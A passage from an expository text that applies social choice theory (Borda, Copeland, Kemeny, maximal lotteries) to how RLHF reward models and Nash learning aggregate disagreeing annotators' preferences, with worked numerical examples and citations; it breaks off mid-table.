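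The result for the plurality rule is fragile, because adding a constant to all the points changes the measure of lost intensity but not the rule. In the fifteen-annotator profile, A has 7 first places to C's 6, but a majority of 8 to 7 prefers C. The loss is 1/7 from following the majority and 1/8 from following the plurality rule, so the plurality rule looks slightly better. If first place earns 2 points and the other places 1 each, the plurality rule still chooses A, but the scores are now 22 and 21. The loss from following the majority falls to 1/22, so majority rule looks better.

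Their result against the Borda rule is more robust. Adding a point to every place makes the proportional loss of points under majority rule even smaller, so it can only strengthen the conclusion. The comparison also gives the Borda rule an advantage, because it measures intensity in Borda's own points. But it gives equal weight to a proportional loss of points and a proportional loss of votes, and a group that cares more about intensity than about majorities could reasonably weight them differently. With three options and fifteen voters, giving intensity about a quarter more weight would be enough to favour the Borda rule.

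## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

A company that trains a language model needs a score for any response the model might write, including responses that no annotator has seen. The standard way to get one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which includes fitting a statistical model to people's comparisons. When people disagree, this fit also acts as a voting rule, which under ideal conditions is the Borda count.

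### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three stages. Annotators first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. If they rank several responses instead, developers often split each ranking into pairs, so the fifteen annotators' rankings of A, B and C become 45 comparisons. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly.

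Most developers fit the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If y's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

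L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

The sum covers all the comparisons. In each one, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if y⁺ scores much higher than y⁻, and a lot if y⁺ scores much lower.

In the last stage, the developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of writing y is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(βr(y)), where β sets how strongly training follows the rewards.

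In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if the annotators are checking arithmetic and sometimes make mistakes. But if they want different things from a response, there is no shared truth to estimate, and fitting the reward model necessarily determines whose preferences prevail.

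### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda's order

Suppose every annotator compares every pair of responses, and each response can receive any reward, whatever the others receive. Let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. If we divide the loss by the number of annotators, its derivative with respect to r(x) is

Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)],

summed over every response y other than x. At the minimum this is zero for each x, so

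Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. If we add ½ to both sides, the right side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all the responses, including x itself. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

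For the fifteen annotators, the left sides of the equations are 16/15 for C, 15/15 for B and 14/15 for A. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.09 for C, 0 for B and −0.09 for A, the same order as their Borda scores of 16, 15 and 14.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and credit Anderson and colleagues with stating its link to the Borda rule in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They describe it as a consequence of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made each comparison.

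Axioms that support the Borda rule therefore also support this idealised fit. However, the last stage of training can make the model almost always write a response that has only a slight lead. Suppose the original language model writes A, B and C equally often. With β = 10, the trained model writes C 63% of the time, B 26% and A 11%. With β = 50, it writes C about 99% of the time, even though seven of the fifteen annotators prefer A to C and seven prefer B to C.

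*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training directly against pairwise preferences without a reward model, gives an example in which the Borda order is harder to accept. Two people rank red>green>blue and three rank blue>red>green. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so a reward model would put red first even though three of the five people like blue best. A defender could say that red is a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual reply, that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

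The result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair at random, and green makes up a share g of the draws. When the opponent is green, red wins every time and blue wins 60% of the time, so red has an advantage of 0.4. When the opponent is red or blue, blue has an advantage of 0.1, counting a response against itself as half a win. Red therefore gets the higher reward only if 0.4g > 0.1(1 − g), or g > 1/5. If green appears less often than that, blue comes first, even though people's preferences are the same and green comes last in both cases.

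### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several annotators' choices for each pair but keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this. Every p(x, y) then becomes 1 or 0, and the left side of the equation becomes the number of rivals x beats by a majority, which is the score the Copeland rule uses to rank options.

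For the fifteen annotators, C beats both rivals and B beats A, so the order is still C, B, A. In the example with colours, blue beats red and green by three votes to two, so blue now comes first, ahead of red. Unlike the Borda rule, the Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. When the labels form a consistent order, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards grow, so it has no minimum. Developers can fix this by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The penalty adds λr(x) to the right side of the equation, which still increases with r(x), so the order of the responses doesn't change. With λ = 0.1, the gap between the rewards for C and B is about 0.08 if we fit all the annotators' choices and about 1.76 if we fit the majority labels. The second reward model predicts that 85% of annotators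 prefer C to B, when the true share is 53%.

### Adding near-copies of a response

Adding near-copies of an option can change the Borda winner, as in Goto's example. A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Suppose it writes a fourth response, B′, and all fifteen annotators rank it directly below B.

| Response | Borda score without B′ | Borda score with B′ |
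|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 21 |
| B | 15 | 30 |
| B′ | | 15 |
| C | 16 | 24 |

B now has the highest score instead of C, because B gains 15 points for beating its near-copy on every ballot, while C gains only 8.

Near-copies can change the order even if nobody has a preference between them, and they can hurt the response they resemble. In the example with colours, suppose there are four identical reds instead of one, and each gets half a point per person against each other red. Each red then scores 14.5 and blue scores 15, so red loses, although it was ahead when there was only one.

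Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formalize this concern in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and hardly changes any other reward. They prove that the standard fit, with the penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

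Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. The weight w(y) is the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies nearer to y than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

−Σ w(x)w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum covers every ordered pair of responses. In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response appears at (0.9, 1), it and the original have a combined weight of about 0.42, not much more than the original had alone.

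The new rewards follow a weighted Borda score, in which beating a rival counts in proportion to the rival's weight. This solves the problem with the copies of red. If the four reds share a third of the total weight, and blue and green have a third each, then each red has a weighted win rate of 63% and blue has 57%, so red is ahead again.

It doesn't solve the problem with B′. If A and C each have a third of the weight and B and B′ have a sixth each, B still comes first, with a weighted win rate of 58% against 52% for C. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each annotator's reward changes only gradually from one point in the space to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators must then choose almost at random between two nearly identical responses, but here all fifteen prefer B to B′. If they were evenly split between the two, C would keep its lead even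 under the ordinary loss, by 24 points to 22.5.

Two responses can be close in wording and still differ in a way that matters to everyone. A recipe that calls for a teaspoon of salt may have nearly the same embedding as one that calls for a cup. Developers who use the weighted loss must choose the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space, and these choices determine what counts as a copy. The proof also assumes that the data contain every pair of responses and show the population's true split on each.

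Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward under the standard loss changed from romance to art. The averages barely changed under the weighted loss. The researchers stress that they designed the test to show the problem, and that it doesn't measure how often near-copies distort real training data.

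### How a response that everyone prefers can score lower

If each response can receive any reward, the fit satisfies unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model must also score new responses, so it computes every reward from the same parameters. Changing the reward of one response usually changes the rewards of others.

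*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature of a response by a fixed weight and adds the results. The paper proves that such a model can violate unanimity even when it has every annotator's complete ranking and the weights minimise the loss exactly. The example starts with three responses, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), that two groups rank in opposite orders. It then adds a near-copy of each response, with the copy of the third placed so that both groups prefer it to the original.

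Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) observe in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that one near-copy is enough. To see why, suppose the two features are length and accuracy, with 0 as a typical level of each. In a different group of fifteen annotators, ten like both features but give accuracy twice the weight of length. The other five care only about length and prefer shorter responses.

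| Response | Length | Accuracy | Place for the ten | Place for the five | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 0.87 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.54 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3rd | 1st | −0.001 |

R′ is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than R, and all fifteen annotators prefer it. But the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.33 for length and 0.21 for accuracy. R′ loses more reward for being shorter than it gains for being more accurate, so its total reward is slightly lower than R's.

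R′ and R are the only pair in which the shorter response is more accurate, and the difference is so small that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. To rank them correctly, the model would have to give accuracy more weight than length, which would worsen its fit to the five larger comparisons. If the model could set each reward separately, it could raise the reward for R′ slightly without changing the others.

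Disagreement contributes to the problem by limiting how large the weights can usefully become. If the other five annotators agreed with the ten, larger and larger weights could keep reducing the loss on every comparison, including the tiny one. Because the five disagree, large weights produce a high loss on their comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget, which goes mainly to comparisons that are frequent or that involve large differences between responses. They also show that if developers limit the size of the weights directly, a linear model can reverse part of a single annotator's ranking.

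The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers a wide range of convex losses, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one doesn't help. These losses also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking the reward model can produce, the model produces that ranking.

Majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only these labels violates unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward model can match all the majorities, so the rule has to go against at least one. A majority of 8 to 7 gets the same label as one of 15 to 0, so the labels don't show which majorities are unanimous and must be respected.

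Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses information about which preferences are unanimous. It considers only rankings that a linear reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and a computer can find the ranking quickly. They present it as a theoretical result and do not claim that it trains better language models.

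### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward model is always enough to solve the problem. If the reward is a polynomial in the features, they can construct a violation for any degree d chosen in advance, using only two features, three annotators and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place the responses so that exactly one polynomial fits the disputed comparisons best, and this polynomial ranks a pair on which the annotators agree in the wrong order. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit.

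In these proofs, the reward model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make it violate unanimity. For a given finite set of distinct responses, a flexible enough model can set each reward separately, which restores unanimity. The theorems therefore don't show that large reward models often violate unanimity in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy suspect that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but they have not proved it.

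Complete agreement on a pair is also rare when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that violates unanimity can then give a response a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

A richer embedding lets the reward model distinguish more responses, but it can also expose more majority cycles, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In Condorcet's paradox, two-thirds of people prefer each response to the next one around the cycle. To match these shares, each response would need a reward log 2 higher than the next, which is impossible because the differences around the cycle must add up to zero. An embedding that represents two of the responses identically hides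 the cycle, but it forces them to have the same reward. In tests on three sets of real preferences, Dong and colleagues found that an embedding of intermediate size often gave the best fit.

Changing the data can be more effective than changing the model. Every comparison has a direction and a length, given by the line from one response to the other in the embedding space. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths. The theorem holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others, as long as at least two annotators weigh the features differently.

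The proof uses the fact that, with such even data, each annotator's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. If the fitted weights go against a change that every annotator likes, turning them towards that change while keeping their size fixed can reduce their angle to every annotator's weights at once. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

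The example with R and R′ is far from this ideal because the difference between P and R is about 158 times as long as the difference between R′ and R. Uniform directions are not enough if lengths vary with direction. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

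Even perfectly uniform data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a reward model should satisfy it. If there are only two groups of annotators, the condition requires the model to follow the larger group completely, even if that group has just 51% of the people. If a few people changed sides, the model would switch entirely to the other group's preferences. A mixture of the two groups' preferences might serve everyone better.

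### One annotator for each comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates nearly all the standard axioms. They argue that this conflict disappears under mild assumptions. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

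This is consistent with the Borda theorem, even though the Borda rule can rank a Condorcet winner below another option, because the two results concern different data. If each pair has only one label, every p(x, y) is 1 or 0, as with majority labels, and the equation for the fitted rewards orders responses by how many of their comparisons they win. A response that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the rewards reproduce it. The Borda theorem still holds because the Borda score is the same as the Copeland score when there is a single vote on each pair.

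However, when each pair gets only one label, a single annotator decides it. Suppose the company compares A, B and C in pairs, picking one of the original fifteen annotators at random for each pair. A majority of 8 to 7 prefers C to each rival, but C wins both of its comparisons only 28% of the time. All three labels match the annotators' majorities only 15% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. A reward model that follows the labels perfectly can therefore still contradict what most of the annotators prefer.

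The assumption resembles how many developers collect data. Procaccia and colleagues note that a language model often writes a new pair of responses for each annotator, so each response appears in only one comparison. But a single comparison gives very little information about either response, so a reward model has to learn from similar responses together. Suppose the data contain 1,500 pairs, each with one response much like A and one much like C, and a different annotator labels each pair. If these annotators are split like the original fifteen, about 800 will favour the response like C and 700 the one like A. A reward model that can't distinguish the pairs is in effect fitting the shares 8/15 and 7/15, so the Borda theorem applies again.

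Halpern and colleagues observe that RLHF's successes include tasks on which evaluators largely agree, which may be another, simpler reason why it has worked well. When everyone ranks the responses the same way, the Borda and Copeland rules give the same order, and a flexible enough reward model will reproduce it. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well RLHF handles disagreement.

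## Comparing options pair by pair: majority rules and lotteries

The Borda rule adds up all the pairwise comparisons that an option wins. Condorcet instead considered each pair separately. An option x beats y if more people rank x above y than y above x. The majority relation records which options beat which, and a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other.

C beats both A and B by 8 to 7 among the fifteen annotators, so it is the Condorcet winner. B beats A by the same margin, so the majority relation ranks the options C>B>A, the same order as the Borda scores.

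### When points and majorities disagree

The two methods disagree in the earlier example with colours, where two people rank red>green>blue and three rank blue>red>green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule chooses red. Everyone ranks red above green, while only three people rank blue above green, so including green raises red's Borda score more than blue's. Without green, both methods would choose blue.

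Changing the points would help here. If first place is worth 1 point and second place is worth w, red scores 2 + 3w and blue scores 3, so blue wins whenever w is below 1/3. But an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters shows that no value of w always selects the Condorcet winner.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | x>y>z |
| 1 | x>z>y |
| 29 | y>x>z |
| 10 | y>z>x |
| 10 | z>x>y |
| 1 | z>y>x |

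Option x beats y by 41 votes to 40 and z by 60 to 21. But if a first place earns 1 point, a second place w and a last place 0, y scores 39 + 31w and x scores 31 + 39w, so y leads for every w below 1, and the two tie at w = 1. A supporter of scoring rules can argue that y deserves to win because it has eight more first places and loses to x by only one vote, and rankings alone can't settle whether that is right.

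### Cycles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's paradox, majority votes among three people form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves several facts about such cycles, assuming that no pair of options ties. In every longer cycle, three of the options form a cycle. Suppose a longer cycle starts with x beating y and y beating z. Either z beats x, so these three form a cycle, or x beats z, so dropping y leaves a shorter cycle and we can repeat the argument. A group with no Condorcet winner always has a cycle, but a group with a Condorcet winner can have one too, because the winner can beat three other options that form a cycle.

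Liu and colleagues show that a reward model can order every pair of options as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This holds for any method of fitting the rewards, not only the Bradley–Terry formula.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a group can still narrow the choice to the Smith set, the smallest set of options that each beat everything outside it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution. No single summary is likely to beat all others, but there may be a group of good summaries that each beat every summary outside it.

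### Why majority rules violate reinforcement

A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one cannot satisfy reinforcement. Two small groups are enough to show this.

| Group | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First, six people | 2 with x>y>z, 2 with y>z>x, 2 with z>x>y |
| Second, three people | 2 with y>x>z, 1 with x>y>z |

The first group forms a symmetrical cycle, so by anonymity and neutrality the rule chooses all three options. In the second group, y is the Condorcet winner, so the rule chooses only y. Since y is the only option chosen in both groups, reinforcement requires the rule to choose only y for all nine people together. But among the nine, x beats both y and z by 5 to 4, so the rule must choose x.

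The argument does not need anonymity or neutrality. Whichever option the rule chooses for the first group, we can relabel the options in the second group's rankings so that this option is its Condorcet winner, and the same contradiction follows. Young and Levenglick proved the conflict in 1978. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), the conflict arises with three options if groups are limited to nine members, but not if they are limited to eight.

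Which condition to give up depends on what we think of the six people in the cycle. Under reinforcement, adding them should not change the second group's choice, because they are tied three ways. Someone who favours majority rule can reply that the six are not neutral between x and y, because four of them prefer x.

### Kemeny's rule

The conflict disappears if the group chooses a whole ranking instead of a single option. Kemeny's rule gives each possible ranking one point every time it orders a pair of options the same way as one person does, then chooses the ranking with the most points. For the two groups above, the points are as follows.

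| Ranking | First group | Second group | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| x>y>z | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| y>x>z | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| y>z>x | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| x>z>y | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| z>x>y | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| z>y>x | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The first group has three tied rankings, and the second group chooses y>x>z, which is not one of them. The groups agree that y could come first, but they have no ranking in common, so reinforcement does not apply and the merged group can choose x>y>z.

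Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings because a ranking's points in a merged group are the sum of its points in the separate groups. If any rankings have the most points in both groups, those rankings and no others have the most in the merged group. The rule also puts a Condorcet winner first, because moving that option up past a rival it beats always adds points. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) credits Young and Levenglick with showing that strong versions of these two properties characterise the rule.

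For the fifteen annotators it returns C>B>A, which agrees with 24 of their 45 pairwise preferences. But a company that needs only one response would use just the top of the ranking, and then the conflict returns. In the example with nine people, y tops one of the first group's rankings and the second group's only ranking, but x is at the top when the two groups are combined.

### Maximal lotteries

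A group can also choose by lottery, which gives each option a probability. In 1984, Peter Fishburn proposed a way to set these probabilities based on a game.

Two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. If they name x and y, the first player receives the majority margin M(x, y) and the second loses the same amount. M(x, y) is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name it. If the majority preferences instead form a cycle, an opponent who knows which option a player will name can always name one that a majority prefers to it, so the players have to randomise.

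A lottery p is maximal if it does not lose on average to any option, that is, if

Σ p(x)M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y,

where the sum covers every option x. The mathematician John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists.

Suppose that in a different group of fifteen, seven people rank x>y>z, five rank y>z>x and three rank z>x>y. Then x beats y by 10 to 5, y beats z by 12 to 3, and z beats x by 8 to 7, so the margins are 5, 9 and 1. The lottery's average margin against each option is

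- against x: p(z) − 5p(y)
- against y: 5p(x) − 9p(z)
- against z: 9p(y) − p(x).

All three are zero if p(z) is five times p(y) and p(x) is nine times p(y). The probabilities must add up to 1, so x gets 9/15, z gets 5/15 and y gets 1/15. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Brandl and Brandt note that there is only one maximal lottery whenever the number of people is odd, so this is the only solution.

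The result looks odd compared with those of the other rules. Option z has the fewest first places and a Borda score of 11, against 17 for both x and y, but it gets five times the probability of y because it is the only option that beats x. Kemeny's rule would instead override the narrow majority for z over x and return x>y>z. Someone who thinks a one-vote margin should count for little may prefer that ranking.

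The lottery is practical to compute even with many options. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*).

### The axioms behind the lottery

Brandl and colleagues prove that two conditions single out maximal lotteries. The first, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups both choose a lottery, the merged group chooses it too. It is weaker than reinforcement because the merged group may also choose other lotteries. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because the two groups' margins are added together when the groups merge. If a lottery does not lose on average to any option in either group, it cannot lose on average to any option in the merged group.

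The maximal lottery avoids the conflict in the nine-person example much as Kemeny's rule does. The first group's only maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third, and the second group's selects y with certainty. Because the two groups have no maximal lottery in common, the merged group can choose x without conflict.

The second condition, composition-consistency, governs how near-copies of an option share its probability. Suppose we add x′ to the fifteen-person cycle, everybody ranks it next to x, and nine of the fifteen prefer x to x′. Together, x and x′ must get the 9/15 probability that x had alone, and they must split it as they would if they were the only two options. Since a majority prefers x to x′, x keeps all 9/15 and x′ gets nothing. The probabilities of y and z don't change.

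No rule that returns a plain set of options can meet both conditions. Brandl and Brandt prove that this remains true if near-copies only have to leave the other options' chances unchanged. Their version also uses some milder assumptions: copying the whole group must not change the result, a lone person who prefers x to y must not get y for certain, a very large group must be able to outweigh a small one, and when several lotteries tie, adding one suitable person must be enough to leave only one of them.

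Each of the two main conditions excludes a rule that the other allows. Random dictatorship picks a person at random and chooses their favourite. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, because it divides the combined probability of x and x′ using only the views of people who rank one of them first. Cubing every margin before solving the game satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In the fifteen-person cycle, cubing would raise x's probability from 60% to 85%. The axioms therefore determine how much the size of a majority should matter. But a margin measures only numbers of people, so the lottery would be the same even if the majority for y over z barely cared and the majority for z over x cared a great deal.

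*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also cites a later theorem by Brandl and Brandt that connects the maximal lottery to Arrow's theorem. If people's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions, including a form of symmetry, only one method of ranking lotteries satisfies anonymity, Pareto optimality and a version of independence, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. Avoiding Arrow's impossibility result this way requires assumptions about how people judge gambles, which their rankings of the options don't show.

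### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model without a reward model. Developers first train a preference model that estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person prefers response y to response y′. They then train two language models against each other, each trying to write the response that people would prefer. In symbols, the method looks for the policy π, meaning the model's probabilities for its responses, that solves

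max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′.

This is Fishburn's game with rescaled payoffs. With n people and no indifference, P(x ≻ y) equals ½ + M(x, y)/2n, and adding a constant to all the payoffs or dividing them by a positive constant doesn't change the best strategy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is the maximal lottery, and that this still holds if people who are indifferent pick at random. Developers should therefore shuffle the order in which annotators see the two responses, because someone who always picks the first would distort the estimates. The equivalence does not account for the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model.

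In the ideal case, a reward model fitted to all the comparisons ranks responses in Borda's order, so the two methods should give different results in the colour example. In the same paper, researchers tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. They trained one copy with a reward model and another with self-play preference optimisation, a relative of Nash learning. In self-play preference optimisation, the model writes several answers and earns a reward for each according to how often people would prefer it to the others.

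| Simulated population | Trained with a reward model | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, with green added | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the test was easy. It had only three possible answers, and self-play used the true shares of people who preferred each colour, taken from the data, instead of a preference model that could make mistakes. The researchers also increased a setting that rewards varied output. In a cycle with equal margins, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, which is also what rewarding variety would produce. A cycle with unequal margins, such as 5, 9 and 1, would have better tested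 whether training finds the right probabilities.

### How often do cycles occur?

The choice between these methods matters more when cycles are common. Liu and colleagues estimate that with three responses, about 6% of all possible mixes of the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that with at least three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

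Their proof uses the Luce model of how annotators form rankings. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Annotators do this independently, and all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. With n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

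1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

We can see why in the simplest case, with three annotators and equal weights. For any three responses, 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate trios, the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

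This theorem is about a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as one about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can instead make a cycle less likely. Under the Luce model, a person prefers a response of weight 3 to one of weight 2 with probability 3/5, so in a large enough pool the majority almost certainly prefers the response with the larger weight. If the set of responses is fixed and all the weights differ, the chance of a cycle therefore falls towards zero as the pool grows.

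A cycle among poor responses may not matter if one good response beats them all. But Liu and colleagues show that the chance of having such a response, called a Condorcet winner, also falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With fifteen annotators, the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−7/8), so doubling a large number of responses nearly halves it.

Real preferences probably have more structure than the Luce model allows. If an odd number of annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal length, the median annotator's favourite beats every other response. Studies of elections suggest that such structure is common. Brandl and colleagues cite William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley's review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". They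 also cite simulations with fifteen voters who prefer nearby options, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty.

But elections rarely have fifty candidates, and a language model can write thousands of responses to one prompt. The evidence from data closer to this case is indirect. In Dong and colleagues' tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations, one part of the reward model's error grew as the model distinguished more items. Cycles would cause this, but so would other preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, the formula can't reproduce the shares of 60%, 60% and 100% in the example with colours, which has no cycle. Cycles are also hard to find in ordinary training data, which often contain only one judgment on each pair.

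### Different answers to the same question

If a company trained its model on the preferences of the fifteen people in the cycle above, 60% of users who asked the question would get x, 33% would get z and 7% would get y. Users might reasonably object to this, especially if the answers differ in substance, not just wording.

Brandl and colleagues argue that whether people accept a lottery depends partly on how random it is and how often the group repeats the decision. Maximal lotteries are random only when there is no clear winner, and in simulations with up to thirty options, they gave a positive probability to fewer than four options on average. To illustrate repetition, Brandl and colleagues describe coworkers who use a lottery every day to decide where to have lunch, so that over a month each of them gets a fair share of good days.

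A language model answers the same question many times, but usually for different people. Even if the proportions are fair across all users, someone who asks once and gets y is not helped by most others getting x. This hardly matters for a poem or a film recommendation, but it matters a lot when two people ask whether they qualify for a benefit and get conflicting advice. That question has a correct answer, though, and the company should look it up instead of polling annotators.

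Liu and colleagues see the variety as an advantage, because a model that gives several answers can preserve minority preferences. But a maximal lottery does this only when there is no Condorcet winner. For the original fifteen annotators, the lottery always gives C, although seven rank A first. If one of the two who rank A>C>B moved B above C, the lottery would always give B. Random dictatorship represents minorities more reliably, but it would give A to 7 users in 15, although the other eight annotators rank A last.

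A company that wants to keep the lottery's fairness between options and still give every user the same answer can run the lottery once for each question and keep the result. When the rankings form a cycle, though, a majority of the annotators may prefer one of the other options to the one drawn.

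## When annotators and stakeholders rank or reject model outputs

The fifteen annotators gave full rankings of three responses, which is more information than most companies collect. To count first or last places, a company must know each annotator's favourite or least favourite among all the responses. But much of the data used to train language models consists of choices between two responses, which developers pool regardless of who made them.

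### What pooled comparisons leave out

Suppose one person ranks three responses A>B>C and another ranks them C>B>A, so they split one to one on every pair. Neither ranks B last, so the least-unhappiness rule picks B. If they instead rank the responses B>A>C and C>A>B, every pair is still tied, but the rule picks A. A company that has only the totals for each pair has the same data in both cases, so it can't tell which response the rule would pick.

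The greatest-happiness rule picks A and C in the first example and B and C in the second, so a company that always chose C would be right both times. But in a third case, where the rankings are A>C>B and B>C>A, every pair is tied again and the rule picks A and B, so no response wins in all three cases.

The fifteen annotators' totals are just as ambiguous. Suppose the five who rank A>B>C switch to B>A>C, and five of the six who rank C>B>A switch to C>A>B. Five people have moved B above A and five have moved A above B, so the totals for every pair stay the same.

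| | First places | Last places | Greatest-happiness rule | Least-unhappiness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
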